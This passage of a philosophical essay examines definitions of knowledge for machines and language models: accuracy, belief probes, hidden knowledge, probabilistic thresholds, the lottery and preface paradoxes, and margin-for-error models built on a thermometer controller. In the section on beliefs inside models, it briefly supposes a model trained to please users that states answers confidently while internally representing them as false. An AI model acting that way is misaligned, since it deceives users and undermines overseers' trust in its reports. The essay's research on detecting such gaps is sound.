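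Kearney and Pilarski then asked what would justify such a prediction. Being accurate at one moment is not enough, because a function that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right. Accuracy could be measured over a longer period, but it is unclear how long the period should be or which situations it should include. Covering every possible situation is infeasible, and no fact about the world determines which smaller set is the right one. They compare this to the fake-barn case, in which Henry's eyesight is reliable in most places but not where he is now.

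They also showed how accuracy can mislead in practice. Using data recorded while a person controlled a robotic arm, they trained two predictions of the elbow's angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. The two had the same target and learning method and differed only in how they represented the arm's state. One prediction rose and fell before the elbow angle did. The other followed the current angle and so predicted nothing, yet it had the lower error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial.

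This is a single example, and a different measure of error, such as one that counted only the moments just before the elbow moved, might have reversed the ranking. But to choose that measure, someone would already need to know that anticipation is what matters. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy is evidence of justification but not the whole of it. They suggest that internal signals about the agent's learning might supply some of the rest.

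### Five definitions for language models

Many studies of what language models know rely on accuracy too. The researcher takes a fact from a database, turns it into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and counts the model as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may answer "Berlin" here and "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded. They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and asked philosophers and computer scientists how far they agreed with each.

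In the table, a model believes a claim if it is much more confident in that claim than in the alternatives. "For" is the share of respondents who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale, and "against" is the share who chose one of the bottom two.

| Definition | The model knows a claim if | What a tester must measure | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It is true, and the model believes it and all its consequences, and nothing that contradicts it | Confidence in the claim and in a large sample of what follows from it | 49% against | 52% for |
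| Justified true belief | It is true, and the model believes it for reasons that are at least partly open to inspection | Confidence, plus sound reasoning or training documents that support the claim | 47% for, 34% against | 57% for |
| Knowledge as basic | It is in the model's store of knowledge | The contents of that store, if there is one | 84% against | 57% against |
| Virtue | It is true, and the model believes it purely as a result of aiming at the truth | What caused the answer, and whether the model relied on a source it treats as reliable | 62% for | 57% for |
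| Prediction | It is true, and the model probably believes it and gets relevant consequences right | The same as for true belief, but only for consequences that matter | 60% against | 36% against, 31% for |

Fierro and colleagues applied some of the definitions to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the claim, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Those two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not know that they are under the true-belief definition. It does know this under the justified definition, because it could explain the classification step by step. It also knows this under the prediction definition, because the rule that mammals do not lay eggs is right for nearly all mammals.

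The true-belief definition seems too strict because it requires a model to believe every consequence of what it believes. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. The requirement also brings back the logical omniscience that made the S5 principles unrealistic. The justified definition seems too lenient, since a model can write a sound explanation when asked for one even if something else produced its original answer.

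The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. They were volunteers, many of whom Fierro and colleagues reached through mailing lists, so the percentages are rough. Respondents judged the definitions using a story about a human scientist who proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. The true-belief question left out the requirement about consequences, so the 52 per cent of computer scientists who agreed with it were accepting a weaker definition than the one in the table.

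Asked directly in the survey whether language models have knowledge now, 54 per cent of philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Computer scientists were split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent saying yes. More computer scientists (55 per cent) than philosophers (24 per cent) said such models could have knowledge in theory. Some of this disagreement may be about the word "know", since the two groups also differed over the definitions.

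### Beliefs inside the model

All five definitions except the one that treats knowledge as basic require belief, and high confidence in an answer may be a poor measure of belief. A model that learned to please its users could give an answer confidently while an internal state represents the answer as false. Economists can elicit people's sincere beliefs by offering bets, but it is unclear whether winning would matter to a language model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore recommends looking inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number.

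The usual tool is a probe, a separate program that takes part of the model's internal state as input and outputs whether the model represents a sentence as true. The probe does not receive the sentence, so its output depends on what the model has computed about the sentence. A successful probe shows that the model's state has mutual information with the truth of the sentence. The rock also had mutual information with human affairs, so mutual information can't be enough for belief.

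Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts on logically related sentences fit together.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Whether a system uses an internal state best distinguishes a belief from a mere trace. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the system's answer changes.

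Herrmann and Levinstein argue that language models could have beliefs. Some critics deny this because a model only predicts the next word, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored humans who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might help a model predict text in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their criteria for belief.

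### Facts a model holds but does not state

If beliefs are internal states, a model may know facts that never appear in its answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines such *hidden knowledge* by comparing two ways of scoring candidate answers to a question, some right and some wrong. An external method scores the candidates from what the model outputs, while an internal method scores them from the model's hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks the answers more accurately than any external one. For example, a model's outputs might favor Hamburg as the capital of Germany, while a score computed from its hidden states puts Berlin first.

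In three language models, the internal method measured more knowledge than every external method tried, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. For example, if the best external method scored 0.50, a gap of that size would put the internal one at 0.70. But no experiment can try every external method, so a better way of questioning the models might narrow the gap.

More recent models seem to have a similar problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model has not encoded from facts that it has encoded but cannot recall, in tests of 13 models. Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts when answering directly, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason at length first. Increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share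 of facts not encoded from 85 to 23 per cent, but improved recall less.

Whether the models *know* the facts they can't recall depends on the definition. Under the runs-and-systems definition, a model knows anything its stored state guarantees, even if it never uses it. If a belief has to guide what the model says or does, an encoded fact the model can't recall is not yet a belief. It may become one partway through an answer, when the model's reasoning brings it up.

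### Which definitions can register a lucky truth

A definition captures a Gettier-like error if it distinguishes a lucky true belief from a sound one. A convenient test case is the controller concluding from a stuck thermometer that the room is at most 22 °C, when the room happens to be that cool.

The error makes no difference under the true-belief definition, because the conclusion is true, and so is everything that follows from it, such as that the room is below 25 °C. It makes no difference under the justified definition either, because the reading supports the controller's conclusion. Under the definition of knowledge as basic, all that matters is whether the claim is in the store. Under the prediction definition, the result depends on the weather, because in a mild month the stuck thermometer supports correct predictions day after day.

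The virtue definition ought to do better, since Linda Zagzebski used it to deal with Gettier's cases. In one of her examples, a conscientious judge follows an impeccable procedure but finds the accused guilty on fabricated evidence. Someone then secretly swaps the accused for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. Zagzebski denies that this is an act of virtue, because the judge's good procedure was not the reason he got the right result.

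Fierro and colleagues retell this story, but their formal definition does not rule out the judge's luck. It requires only that the claim be true, that the model believe it, and that nothing but an aim at truth produced the belief, and the judge meets all three conditions. To rule out luck, the definition would also have to require that the way the model formed the belief explains why the belief is true.

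Two of the definitions Flint rejected come closer. A thermometer stuck on "low" has no mutual information with the room's temperature, even in the hours when it happens to be right. The kidnapping test can also reveal the fault. Suppose the controller takes a reading at noon and acts on it for an hour, and at 12:05 a tester moves it from a cool room to a hot one. With a working thermometer, the controller leaves the cooling off until one o'clock, which is worse than if it had been in the hot room at noon. With a stuck thermometer, it would have left the cooling off anyway, so the move makes no difference, and by this test the controller has no knowledge of the temperature.

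Both measures depend on which cases the tester includes. If half the thermometers in the sample work and half are stuck on "low", their readings share an average of 0.31 bits of information with the room. That figure describes the whole sample, so it can't be used to tell a sound belief from a lucky one. Mutual information is even less useful for a fact that doesn't vary. The capital of Germany has zero entropy, so its mutual information with anything is zero unless the tester also considers worlds in which Germany has a different capital.

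The research on internal states helps establish that a model has a belief, which a Gettier-like error requires, but it does not show whether the belief is true by luck. Suppose a model learned the date of a battle from a web page whose author had guessed it correctly. The model could encode the date, rank it above the alternatives and use it in its answers, just as it would if it had learned the date from a careful historian.

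## What probability adds, and what it cannot see

The possible-worlds model treats rare and common faults alike, although an engineer might ignore a very rare fault and replace a thermometer that often gets stuck. We can represent the difference by assigning each world a probability. We can then also try a simple definition of knowledge, in which an agent knows a claim if it is true and the agent gives it a high enough probability.

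### Giving each world a weight

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, two of the authors of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, worked out how to combine the model with probability. In their version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains, each world comes with a probability distribution. Two conditions connect the distribution with what the agent knows: it covers only worlds the agent considers possible, and all the worlds it covers share the same distribution. In the simplest case, there is one distribution for each local state, and the probability of a claim is:

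> P(φ) = the total probability of the worlds, among those with the agent's local state, in which φ is true

To find the numbers, the designer gives every run a probability, keeps the runs that are compatible with the agent's local state, and rescales them so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after a reading of 20 °C, the thermometer is working with a probability of 0.99. If it is stuck, the reading says nothing about the room, which is at most 22 °C with a probability of 0.6. Let φ again be the claim that the room is at most 22 °C. Then:

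> P(φ) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.996

The designer can now write "the controller gives φ a probability of at least 0.99" as a formula and combine it with formulas about knowledge. One formula about probability can also contain another. In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (2013) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is usually wrong. Someone who hears him announce that rain is likely may think there is less than a 1/3 chance that the probability of rain is at least 1/2.

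Sometimes nobody knows the probability of an event, and the model can represent that ignorance without inventing a number. In the encyclopedia's example, a computer selects 0 or 1 by an unknown method. If it selects 0, someone tosses a fair coin, and if it selects 1, they toss a coin that lands heads with probability 2/3. An agent that can't see the selection doesn't know the probability of heads, but it knows that the probability is at least 1/2.

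*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* notes that standard models of probability have the same omniscience problem as models of knowledge, so adding weights does not make the agent a more realistic reasoner. For example, the eavesdropper with the public key gives the correct text a probability of 1 without having to work it out.

### Certainty and high probability

The strictest way to define knowledge from probability is to require a probability of 1, which Halpern calls certainty. He proved that certainty obeys nearly the same laws as knowledge in S5. It has closure and both introspection principles, but an agent can be certain of something false. This can happen only in worlds that the agent's distribution gives probability 0. If every world has positive probability, certainty obeys S5 in full. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber rely on this in *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified* to define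 knowledge as a probability of 1.

This doesn't help the controller. As long as a stuck thermometer in a hot room has positive probability, the controller is not certain of φ. If the designer gives all faults probability 0, the controller becomes certain of φ, even when the thermometer is stuck at 20 °C in a 30 °C room. By Halpern's theorem, this mistake has probability 0, but only under the distribution that left out the fault.

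The alternative is a threshold below 1. On the so-called Lockean thesis, an agent believes a claim if it gives the claim a probability of at least some number *r*, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Someone can then believe a positive medical test while allowing for a false positive. Adding truth gives a definition of knowledge:

> The agent knows φ if φ is true and P(φ) ≥ r

With *r* at 0.99, the controller knows that the room is at most 22 °C if its thermometer is working, even though it cannot rule out a fault. Under this definition, an agent can also be wrong about what it knows. If the thermometer is stuck and the room is hot, the controller doesn't know φ but assigns a probability of 0.996 to knowing it, just as the man with the stopped clock thinks he knows the time.

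The lottery is a problem for this definition. Someone who holds one of a million tickets assigns a probability of 0.999999 to its losing, and so counts as knowing that it will lose if it does. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. Suppose a newspaper misprints one winning number in a thousand. A reader assigns a probability of only 0.999 to the printed number being right, yet many people would say that a reader of an accurate report knows which number won. If the threshold is low enough for the reader to count as knowing this, the holder of a losing ticket also counts as knowing, before the draw, that it will lose.

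### The lottery and preface paradoxes

Thresholds also conflict with closure. An agent whose beliefs are closed under conjunction believes "A and B" whenever it believes A and believes B. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that a threshold below 1 rules this out. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, and a threshold of 0.99:

1. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the agent believes of each one that it will lose.
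2. The probability that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 0.98, so the agent does not believe this.
3. The probability that all 100 tickets will lose is 0. With closure, the agent would have to believe it anyway.

For any other threshold below 1, a large enough lottery has the same effect.

Requiring the beliefs to be true does not remove the problem. Suppose ticket 57 is going to win. For each of the other 99 tickets, the agent correctly believes that the ticket will lose, so by the threshold definition the agent knows this. If knowledge were closed under conjunction, the agent would know that all 99 will lose. It also knows that one ticket must win, so it would know before the draw that the winner is ticket 57, even though it gives that outcome a probability of 0.01.

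In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but apologizes in the preface for the errors that must remain. Suppose the book contains 500 claims, each has a probability of 0.99, and errors are independent. The probability that all 500 are true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so she gives a probability of about 0.9934 to there being at least one error. This is above the threshold, so she believes it too, and her 501 beliefs cannot all be true. Unlike in the lottery, the original 500 could all be true. She would then know each of them under the threshold definition, and by closure she would know that the book has no errors, although she considers this very unlikely.

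Patrick Suppes proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability. Two premises with probability 0.99 therefore guarantee a conclusion with probability at least 0.98. A hundred such premises guarantee nothing. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, but the probability that they all lose is 0. If each of 500 premises has a probability of 0.99998, the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.99.

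The choice is therefore between a threshold below 1 and closure. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber keep the threshold and regard the failure of closure as a way out of the lottery paradox. A machine built on this principle must track the probabilities of its beliefs, or at least how many uncertain premises each conclusion depends on, because it can't store its beliefs as plain facts and reason freely from them later.

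The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb found a way to keep both in some cases by letting the threshold depend on the probability distribution. A set of worlds is *stable* if each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined. The agent believes whatever is true in every world in the set, and the threshold is the set's probability. For the controller, the set containing only the working world is stable, because 0.99 is more than 0.01. The controller then believes φ, that its thermometer works, and the conjunction of the two. It has exactly the same beliefs under Moses and Shoham's definition, in which an agent believes whatever must be true if nothing is faulty.

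In the lottery, each of the 100 worlds has a probability of 0.01. A set that leaves out even one of them is not stable, so the agent believes only what is certain and does not believe that its ticket will lose. This agrees with the usual intuition, but the method is sensitive to how the designer describes the worlds. Suppose the designer splits the working world into 1,000 equally likely worlds with slightly different room temperatures. Each now has a probability of 0.00099, which is less than the 0.01 outside the set. The set is no longer stable, so the controller loses its belief in φ although its evidence is the same. Models based on normality can also derive their ranking of worlds from probabilities, but they define belief differently.

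### The same probability in a lucky world

Even if one gives up closure, the threshold definition can't handle the stuck thermometer. These are the three possibilities after a reading of 20 °C, with a threshold of 0.99:

| World | Its probability | Is φ true? | Controller's P(φ) | Knows φ by the threshold definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer works | 0.99 | Yes | 0.996 | Yes |
| Stuck, room at most 22 °C | 0.006 | Yes | 0.996 | Yes |
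| Stuck, room above 22 °C | 0.004 | No | 0.996 | No |

In the second row, the controller is right by luck, but the definition counts its belief as knowledge. Raising the threshold to 0.997 would exclude this case, but it would also exclude the first row, where nothing is wrong.

P(φ) depends only on the controller's local state, which is the same in all three rows, so P(φ) is also the same whatever probabilities we choose. This holds for anything else the controller could calculate from its evidence. To separate the first row from the second, a definition has to use a fact about the world that is not in the controller's evidence, such as whether the thermometer works. Whether φ is true is also such a fact, but it separates only the third row from the others.

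Some recent work doesn't require knowledge to be true. Wang (2026), in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic*, describes an attacker who tries to infer someone's disease from leaked data and assigns the three candidates probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.6, the attacker counts as having settled on the first candidate, whether or not it is correct. With probabilities of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, the attacker hasn't settled on any. Wang requires this threshold to be above 1/2 so that two values can never both qualify. This may be the right thing to measure for protecting privacy, since an attacker may act on a confident guess even if it is wrong. But it measures only the attacker's confidence, so it doesn't distinguish a well-founded guess from a lucky or wrong one.

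### Adding a second thermometer

A defender of the probabilistic approach can point out that the controller's distribution includes the fault as well as P(φ). The controller can therefore calculate that it has a 0.4 per cent chance of being wrong and a 0.6 per cent chance of being right even though the thermometer is stuck. If these chances are too high, the remedy is to get more evidence.

Suppose the designer adds a second thermometer that shows only "low" (at most 22 °C) or "high". It works with a probability of 0.99, and its faults are independent of the first thermometer and of the room. When broken, it shows "low" half the time. It therefore shows "low" with a probability of 0.995 in a cool room and 0.005 in a hot one. If the first thermometer reads 20 °C and the second shows "low", the calculation is:

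1. The first thermometer works, and the second shows "low": 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505.
2. The first is stuck, the room is cool, and the second shows "low": 0.006 × 0.995 = 0.00597.
3. The first is stuck, the room is hot, and the second shows "low": 0.004 × 0.005 = 0.00002.
4. Dividing the first two numbers by the sum of all three gives P(φ) = 0.99998.

If the second thermometer shows "high" instead, P(φ) falls to about 0.56, and the controller should no longer rely on φ. In a hot room, a working second thermometer nearly always exposes a stuck first one. In a cool room, the two agree and the fault goes unnoticed, though the controller's conclusion is still better supported than before because it now also rests on a working thermometer. Comparing readings therefore catches a stuck thermometer only when its reading is wrong. To find one that happens to be right, someone has to test the thermometer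 itself, as the engineer did when she warmed it in her hand.

Both thermometers can still be broken when the room happens to be cool. Such cases are about 200 times rarer than lucky cases with one thermometer, but the controller can't identify them because it has the same two readings, and the same probability of 0.99998, as when both thermometers work.

The improvement also depends on the faults being independent. Suppose that one in ten of the first thermometer's faults comes from a power surge that also leaves the second stuck on "low". The three designs then compare as follows, when all the available readings indicate a cool room:

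| Design | P(φ) | Chance of being right with no working thermometer | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 0.996 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Two, with independent faults | 0.99998 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
| Two, with some shared faults | 0.99958 | 0.00063 | 0.00042 |

The shared fault makes an error about 20 times as likely as it would be with independent thermometers. More thermometers on the same power supply would hardly help. The surge would affect them all, so the chance of error would never fall below about 0.0004. If the designer didn't think of the surge, the controller would still calculate a P(φ) of 0.99998, and nothing in its calculations would show that anything was missing.

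### How sure an agent must be when it acts

Designers often need to decide how confident a machine must be before it acts. The non-probabilistic answer was Moses's principle that if φ is a necessary condition for an action, the agent must know φ when it acts. In *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020), Zamir and Moses looked for a counterpart for systems that only need φ to be true with high probability.

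They begin with an example in which Alice and Bob should fire at the same time, but each message between them has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost. When Alice receives the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages. If he receives at least one, he replies "yes" and then fires. Otherwise he replies "no" and doesn't fire. Alice always fires. Both fire in 99 per cent of these cases, since Bob misses both messages only 1 per cent of the time. When Alice fires, she is in one of three states:

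| Bob's reply | How often | Alice's belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" arrives | 0.891 | 1 |
| "No" arrives | 0.009 | 0 |
| Nothing arrives | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The system meets a 99 per cent requirement even though Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob will not. Her average belief that Bob will fire is 0.891 × 1 + 0.009 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99, which is also the probability that both fire.

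Zamir and Moses proved that these numbers are always equal, under certain assumptions:

> The agent's expected belief in φ when it acts = the probability that φ is true when it acts

The proof takes the runs in which the agent acts and groups them by the agent's local state when it acts. Within each group, the agent's belief is by definition the share of runs in which φ is true. The average of these shares, weighted by group size, is the agent's expected belief. By the law of total probability, it is also the overall share of runs in which φ is true.

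The theorem assumes a finite set of runs with known probabilities, an agent that can tell the time, and an action that occurs at most once in a run. It also assumes that, in each local state, whether φ is true is independent of whether the agent acts. Independence is needed because an agent might, for example, toss a fair coin to decide whether to act. If φ is "the agent does not act", the agent's belief in φ is 1/2 before it acts, but φ is false whenever it acts. Independence holds if the local state determines whether the agent acts, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far.

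The theorem also limits how often an agent can act on weak beliefs. If φ is true with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then the agent's belief in φ is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε when it acts. Zamir and Moses describe such an agent as *probably approximately knowing* φ. For example, with ε = 0.01, if φ is true at least 99.99 per cent of the time when the agent acts, its belief in φ must be at least 0.99 on at least 99 per cent of those occasions.

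To see why, suppose its belief was below 0.99 on more than 1 per cent of them. Its doubt on those occasions would be more than 0.01, so its average doubt would be more than 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. By the theorem, φ would then be false more than 0.01 per cent of the time, which contradicts the requirement.

The threshold for belief must be slightly lower than the required probability. Zamir and Moses constructed systems that meet a requirement even though the agent's belief almost never reaches that probability. For example, an agent can satisfy a 99 per cent requirement if its belief is 0.98999 on 99.9 per cent of occasions and 1 on the rest. But an agent can often do better by not acting when its belief is low. If Alice does not fire after a "no", the probability that both fire, given that she fires, rises from 0.99 to about 0.999.

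To apply the result to the controller, suppose it may turn off the cooling only if the room is at most 22 °C with a probability of at least 0.9999, and it does so whenever its thermometers indicate a cool room as above. Two independent thermometers meet this requirement, but a single thermometer does not, and neither do two with the shared fault. However, the theorem counts every occasion on which φ is true, including the lucky ones. The single thermometer's 0.996 includes 0.99 from when it works and 0.006 from luck, and a requirement on the total does not limit the luck separately.

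The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs are the correct conditional probabilities for the system. A trained model's confidence may not match those probabilities, which is a question of calibration. Even for the simple controller, someone has to supply the probabilities of faults.

A probability is easier to justify when the machines generate the randomness themselves. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies machines that must all make the same decision within a fixed number of rounds, although any message between them may get lost. No deterministic program can guarantee this. In a randomized algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, one machine rolls a die with as many sides as there are rounds and passes on the result. The machines can disagree only if the die lands on one particular number, so with 100 rounds they disagree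 at most 1 per cent of the time.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no algorithm can do better, closing a small gap left by an earlier bound of 1/101. Their proof still relies on indistinguishable runs, because a machine must make each decision with the same probability in any two runs that it can't tell apart. The 1 per cent limit holds whichever messages get lost, provided that the losses don't depend on the roll of the die. No such die determines whether a thermometer gets stuck, so the designer has to estimate that probability from records of other thermometers' failures, which may not include a power surge that disables two at once.

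## Two models in which justified true belief and knowledge come apart

The controller calculates probabilities from its readings, and these are the same whether its belief is sound or lucky. Two models from philosophy avoid this problem by making knowledge depend on the real state of the world, while belief depends only on the agent's evidence. One compares a reading with the true value, and the other ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. In both models, a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge, and we can calculate when this happens.

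### A reading and a real value

Gettier's argument works only if readers agree that Smith does not know. Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic, wanted to reach the same conclusion without relying on reactions to stories. *Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic* (Williamson, 2013) does this with models in which an agent's ignorance grows with the gap between appearance and reality. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) uses the example of someone judging the position of a clock hand by eye, but a thermometer fits the model just as well.

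Each possible world is a pair of numbers, the real temperature and the reading. The agent always knows the reading. Write *m* for the margin for error, and call the distance between the reading and the real temperature the *error*. Then:

The agent believes that the real temperature is within *m* of the reading, but knows only that it is within *m* + error.

If the reading is exactly right, the known range and the believed range are the same. Even then, the agent doesn't know the exact temperature, because its instrument can't distinguish values that are very close together. As the error grows, the known range must widen, or it would eventually leave out the real temperature and the agent would "know" something false. The believed range stays the same because the agent can't detect the error. A belief counts as justified here if the agent would know it to be true were the reading exact.

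Suppose the controller's thermometer reads 20 °C and the margin is 2 degrees. The controller believes that the room is between 18 and 22 °C. If the room is actually at 20 °C, this belief is knowledge. If the room is at 21 °C, the reading is off by 1 degree, so the controller knows only that the room is between 17 and 23 °C. Its belief that the room is at most 22 °C is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, because the controller cannot rule out 23 °C.

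At 21 °C nothing has broken and all the controller's beliefs are true. Williamson therefore finds the case closer to Henry and the fake barns than to Gettier's original cases, where the person reasons from a false belief. The model also produces cases like Gettier's. If the room is at 23 °C, the controller's belief that it is between 18 and 22 °C is false. The controller also believes everything that follows from this, including that the room is at least 18 °C. That belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the controller now knows only that the room is between 15 and 25 °C.

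The model also lacks the symmetry of the runs-and-systems definition. Under that definition, if an agent in one world cannot rule out a second, an agent in the second cannot rule out the first. In this model, a controller with a reading of 20 °C in a 30 °C room cannot rule out that the room is at 20 °C, but with the same reading in a 20 °C room, it knows that the room is not at 30 °C. An agent can thus be badly fooled without realizing it, and the mere possibility of being fooled doesn't remove its knowledge when it isn't being fooled.

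### Knowing without knowing that one knows

In the reading-and-reality model, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Suppose the room temperature and the reading are both 20 °C. The controller knows that the room is at most 22 °C. But for all it knows, the room is at 21 °C, in which case it would not know this, so it doesn't know that it knows the room is at most 22 °C.

We can also argue for this without the rule about errors. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, restate an argument of Williamson's that uses only a principle about margins: whatever the real temperature is, the most an agent can know is that it lies within *m* of that value. With a margin of 2 degrees and both the room and the reading at 20 °C, the argument is:

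1. The controller knows that the room is not at 23 °C.
2. Suppose that it also knows that it knows this.
3. It knows the principle about margins, so it knows that if the room were at 21 °C, it could not know that the room is not at 23 °C.
4. It can therefore infer that the room is not at 21 °C.
5. But 21 °C is within the margin, so the controller can't know this. The supposition in step 2 must be false.

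A controller can know something without knowing that it knows it, and its own evidence can even make it very unlikely that it knows. Williamson calls this improbable knowing. Suppose that temperatures come in steps of 0.1 degrees and that every step is equally likely beforehand. When the room and the reading are both at 20 °C, the controller's knowledge leaves open 41 temperatures, from 18.0 to 22.0 °C. It therefore knows that the room is at most 22 °C, but it would know this at only one of those temperatures, 20.0 °C. On its own evidence, the probability that it knows this is 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. With steps of 0.01 degrees, the probability would be 1/401. Williamson argues that stricter standards don't remove improbable knowing, because they widen the margin and so leave more values open.

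This creates a problem for anyone who wants a machine to act on what it knows. Williamson imagines that Hamlet should do something if and only if he knows a certain claim. Hamlet does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he doesn't. Williamson answers that Hamlet should act, but would have a good excuse if he didn't. An engineer cannot build that answer into a controller that sees only its reading, because in this model two controllers with the same reading can differ in what they know. The robot in the earlier example could follow the rule "halt when you know you are in the goal" because what it knew depended only on its local state. In this model, the engineer can instead have the controller act on its beliefs, or give it more evidence.

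### A rival in which knowledge iterates

Cohen and Comesaña think that a small error should make no difference to what an agent knows. If a thermometer has a margin of 2 degrees, a reading of 20 °C in a 21 °C room is to be expected. In their model, the agent knows everything it believes as long as the real temperature is within the margin. If the real temperature is outside the margin, the known range extends only toward the real temperature, and just far enough to include it.

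A similar model follows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, give a general definition of this kind. For the thermometer, the agent can't rule out any temperature in its believed range, or any that is at least as close to the reading as the real temperature is. The range then grows on both sides. With a reading of 20 °C and a margin of 2 degrees, the three models give these known ranges, in °C:

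| Real temperature | Believed range | Williamson | Cohen and Comesaña | Stalnaker's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18–22 | 18–22 | 18–22 | 18–22 |
| 21 | 18–22 | 17–23 | 18–22 | 18–22 |
| 23 | 18–22 (false) | 15–25 | 18–23 | 17–23 |
| 30 | 18–22 (false) | 8–32 | 18–30 | 10–30 |

At 21 °C, the controller knows in both rival models that the room is at most 22 °C. It also knows that it knows this, because it would know this at every temperature it can't rule out.

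The rival models still contain Gettier-like errors, but only where the agent has a false belief. At 23 °C, the controller's belief that the room is between 18 and 22 °C is false. It implies that the room is at least 18 °C, which is true and justified. On Stalnaker's approach the controller doesn't know this, because it can't rule out 17 °C. In Cohen and Comesaña's model the controller does know this, and their example of an error is more contrived. The controller believes that the room is either between 18 and 22 °C or at exactly 23 °C, because that follows from its false belief. The claim is true only because the room is at 23 °C. The controller doesn't know the claim is true, since for all it knows the room is at 22.5 °C.

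Neither rival has fake-barn cases. In both, whenever all the agent's beliefs about the temperature are true, they are also knowledge. Cohen and Comesaña count this as an advantage, because many philosophers who accept Gettier's cases are less sure that Henry lacks knowledge in the fake-barn case.

### How much a small error matters

The choice between the models depends largely on whether a slightly wrong reading can give an agent knowledge that an exact one could not. Weatherson argues in *Margins and Errors* that it can't. In his example, a digital scale with a margin of 10 grams reads 832 grams when the object weighs 830. The user believes that the weight is between 822 and 842 grams, which rules out 821. But if the scale had shown exactly 830, the user would have known only that the weight was between 820 and 840, which doesn't rule out 821. It would be strange if the less accurate reading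 let the user know that the weight isn't 821 grams.

Surveys look like a counterexample. Suppose 26 per cent of a population would answer yes to some question, and a good random sample gives 28 per cent, with a margin of error of 4 points. The researcher seems able to know that the true figure is between 24 and 32 per cent, although a sample that gave exactly 26 would not have ruled out 23. Weatherson replies that the survey measured the people in the sample perfectly, and the researcher then extrapolated to everyone else. The owner of an inaccurate scale has a reason to adjust it, but a small difference between sample and population doesn't show that anyone should have run the survey differently.

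Williamson also has an argument that doesn't need the principle about better and worse measurements. If the real value is very near the edge of the believed range, the belief could easily have been false. For example, a thermometer that reads 20 °C in a 21.9 °C room might just as easily have read 20 °C in a 22.1 °C room. This argument is persuasive near the edge but much weaker in the middle. If the thermometer reads 20 °C in a 20.1 °C room, the known range in his model is 17.9 to 22.1 °C, so the controller doesn't know that the room is at most 22 °C. Only the principle supports that conclusion.

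Cohen and Comesaña find such verdicts hard to accept. Someone goes outside, where it feels like 70 degrees, and tells a friend that it is at least 65. A thermometer then shows 69. With a margin of 5 degrees, Williamson's model implies that the speaker didn't know it was at least 65, although few people would find anything wrong with the remark.

Their own model has an awkward consequence. When the reading is 20 °C and the room is at exactly 22 °C, the controller knows that the room is at most 22 °C, and so knows that it isn't even a thousandth of a degree warmer. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, report that Williamson calls this "cliff-edge knowledge" and thinks it absurd for anyone with ordinary powers of perception. His example is a person who knows by eye that a tree 13.793 meters high isn't 13.792 meters high.

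One reply to Weatherson uses the example of a thermometer that shows a range instead of a number. It displays "58 to 62" without calculating that range from a more precise estimate, and values in the middle are no more likely than those at the ends. If the temperature is 58 degrees and the thermometer is sound, the user seems to know that it isn't 57. Weatherson's principle doesn't apply to this case, because every range that includes the real temperature is equally accurate.

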